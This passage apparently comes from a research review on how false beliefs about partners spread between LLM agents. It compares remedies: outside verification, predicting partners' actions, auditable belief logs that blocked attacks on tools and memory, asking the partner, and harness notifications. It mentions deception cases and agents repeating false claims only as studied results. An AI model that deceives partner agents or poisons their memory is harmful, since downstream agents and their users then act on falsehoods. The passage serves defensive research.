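The checks used GPT-4o-mini and a knowledge base that the researchers had built themselves. They worked well partly because the right answer was available somewhere. Jamshidi's defence also relies on outside verification, and it lowers trust in unreliable agents and isolates the worst ones. It reduced the factor by which errors grew from 1.34 to 1.08, so errors still increased slightly. Neither method would easily catch a false claim about a partner's mind, because no knowledge base lists what B thinks about room 3.

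### Remedies that need a test

An agent could also check its view of a partner against what the partner does. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests having agents predict each other's next actions and treating large errors as a sign of a poor partner model. This might catch Charlie's mistake if Charlie expects to find Alpha in Room 8. It would miss a correct prediction made for the wrong reason, such as expecting B to leave room 3 because B supposedly thinks the room is empty. It would also miss a false belief that becomes true because agents act on it, as in the stag hunt.

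Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose that agents record each belief with its strength, uncertainty, evidence and the reliability of its source. Software would reject large belief changes backed by little evidence and discount agreement between agents that rely on the same source. This addresses the problem of repetition directly, but the evidence for it is thin. The simulation results depend on the random processes the paper assumes. A prototype reduced unsafe responses in 1,013 deception cases from 68% to 8%, and blocked every attack in 400 tests of tools and memory. None of these tests followed a false belief from one agent to another.

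None of these studies tests the most obvious remedy for a doubtful inference about a partner, which is to ask the partner. Xie and colleagues' software comes closest, but it requests a correction from the agent that sent the claim. If A writes that B found nothing in room 3, the software would ask A, even though B is the one who knows. A question takes only a short message, but agents seldom ask one unprompted, and the partner may not reply in time.

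In the Room 8 case, Charlie should not need to ask. The game had already notified Alpha that its move had failed, and the harness could send the same notice to everyone who had read the announcement, much as the harness built by Xue and colleagues alerts coding agents when a partner changes a contract.
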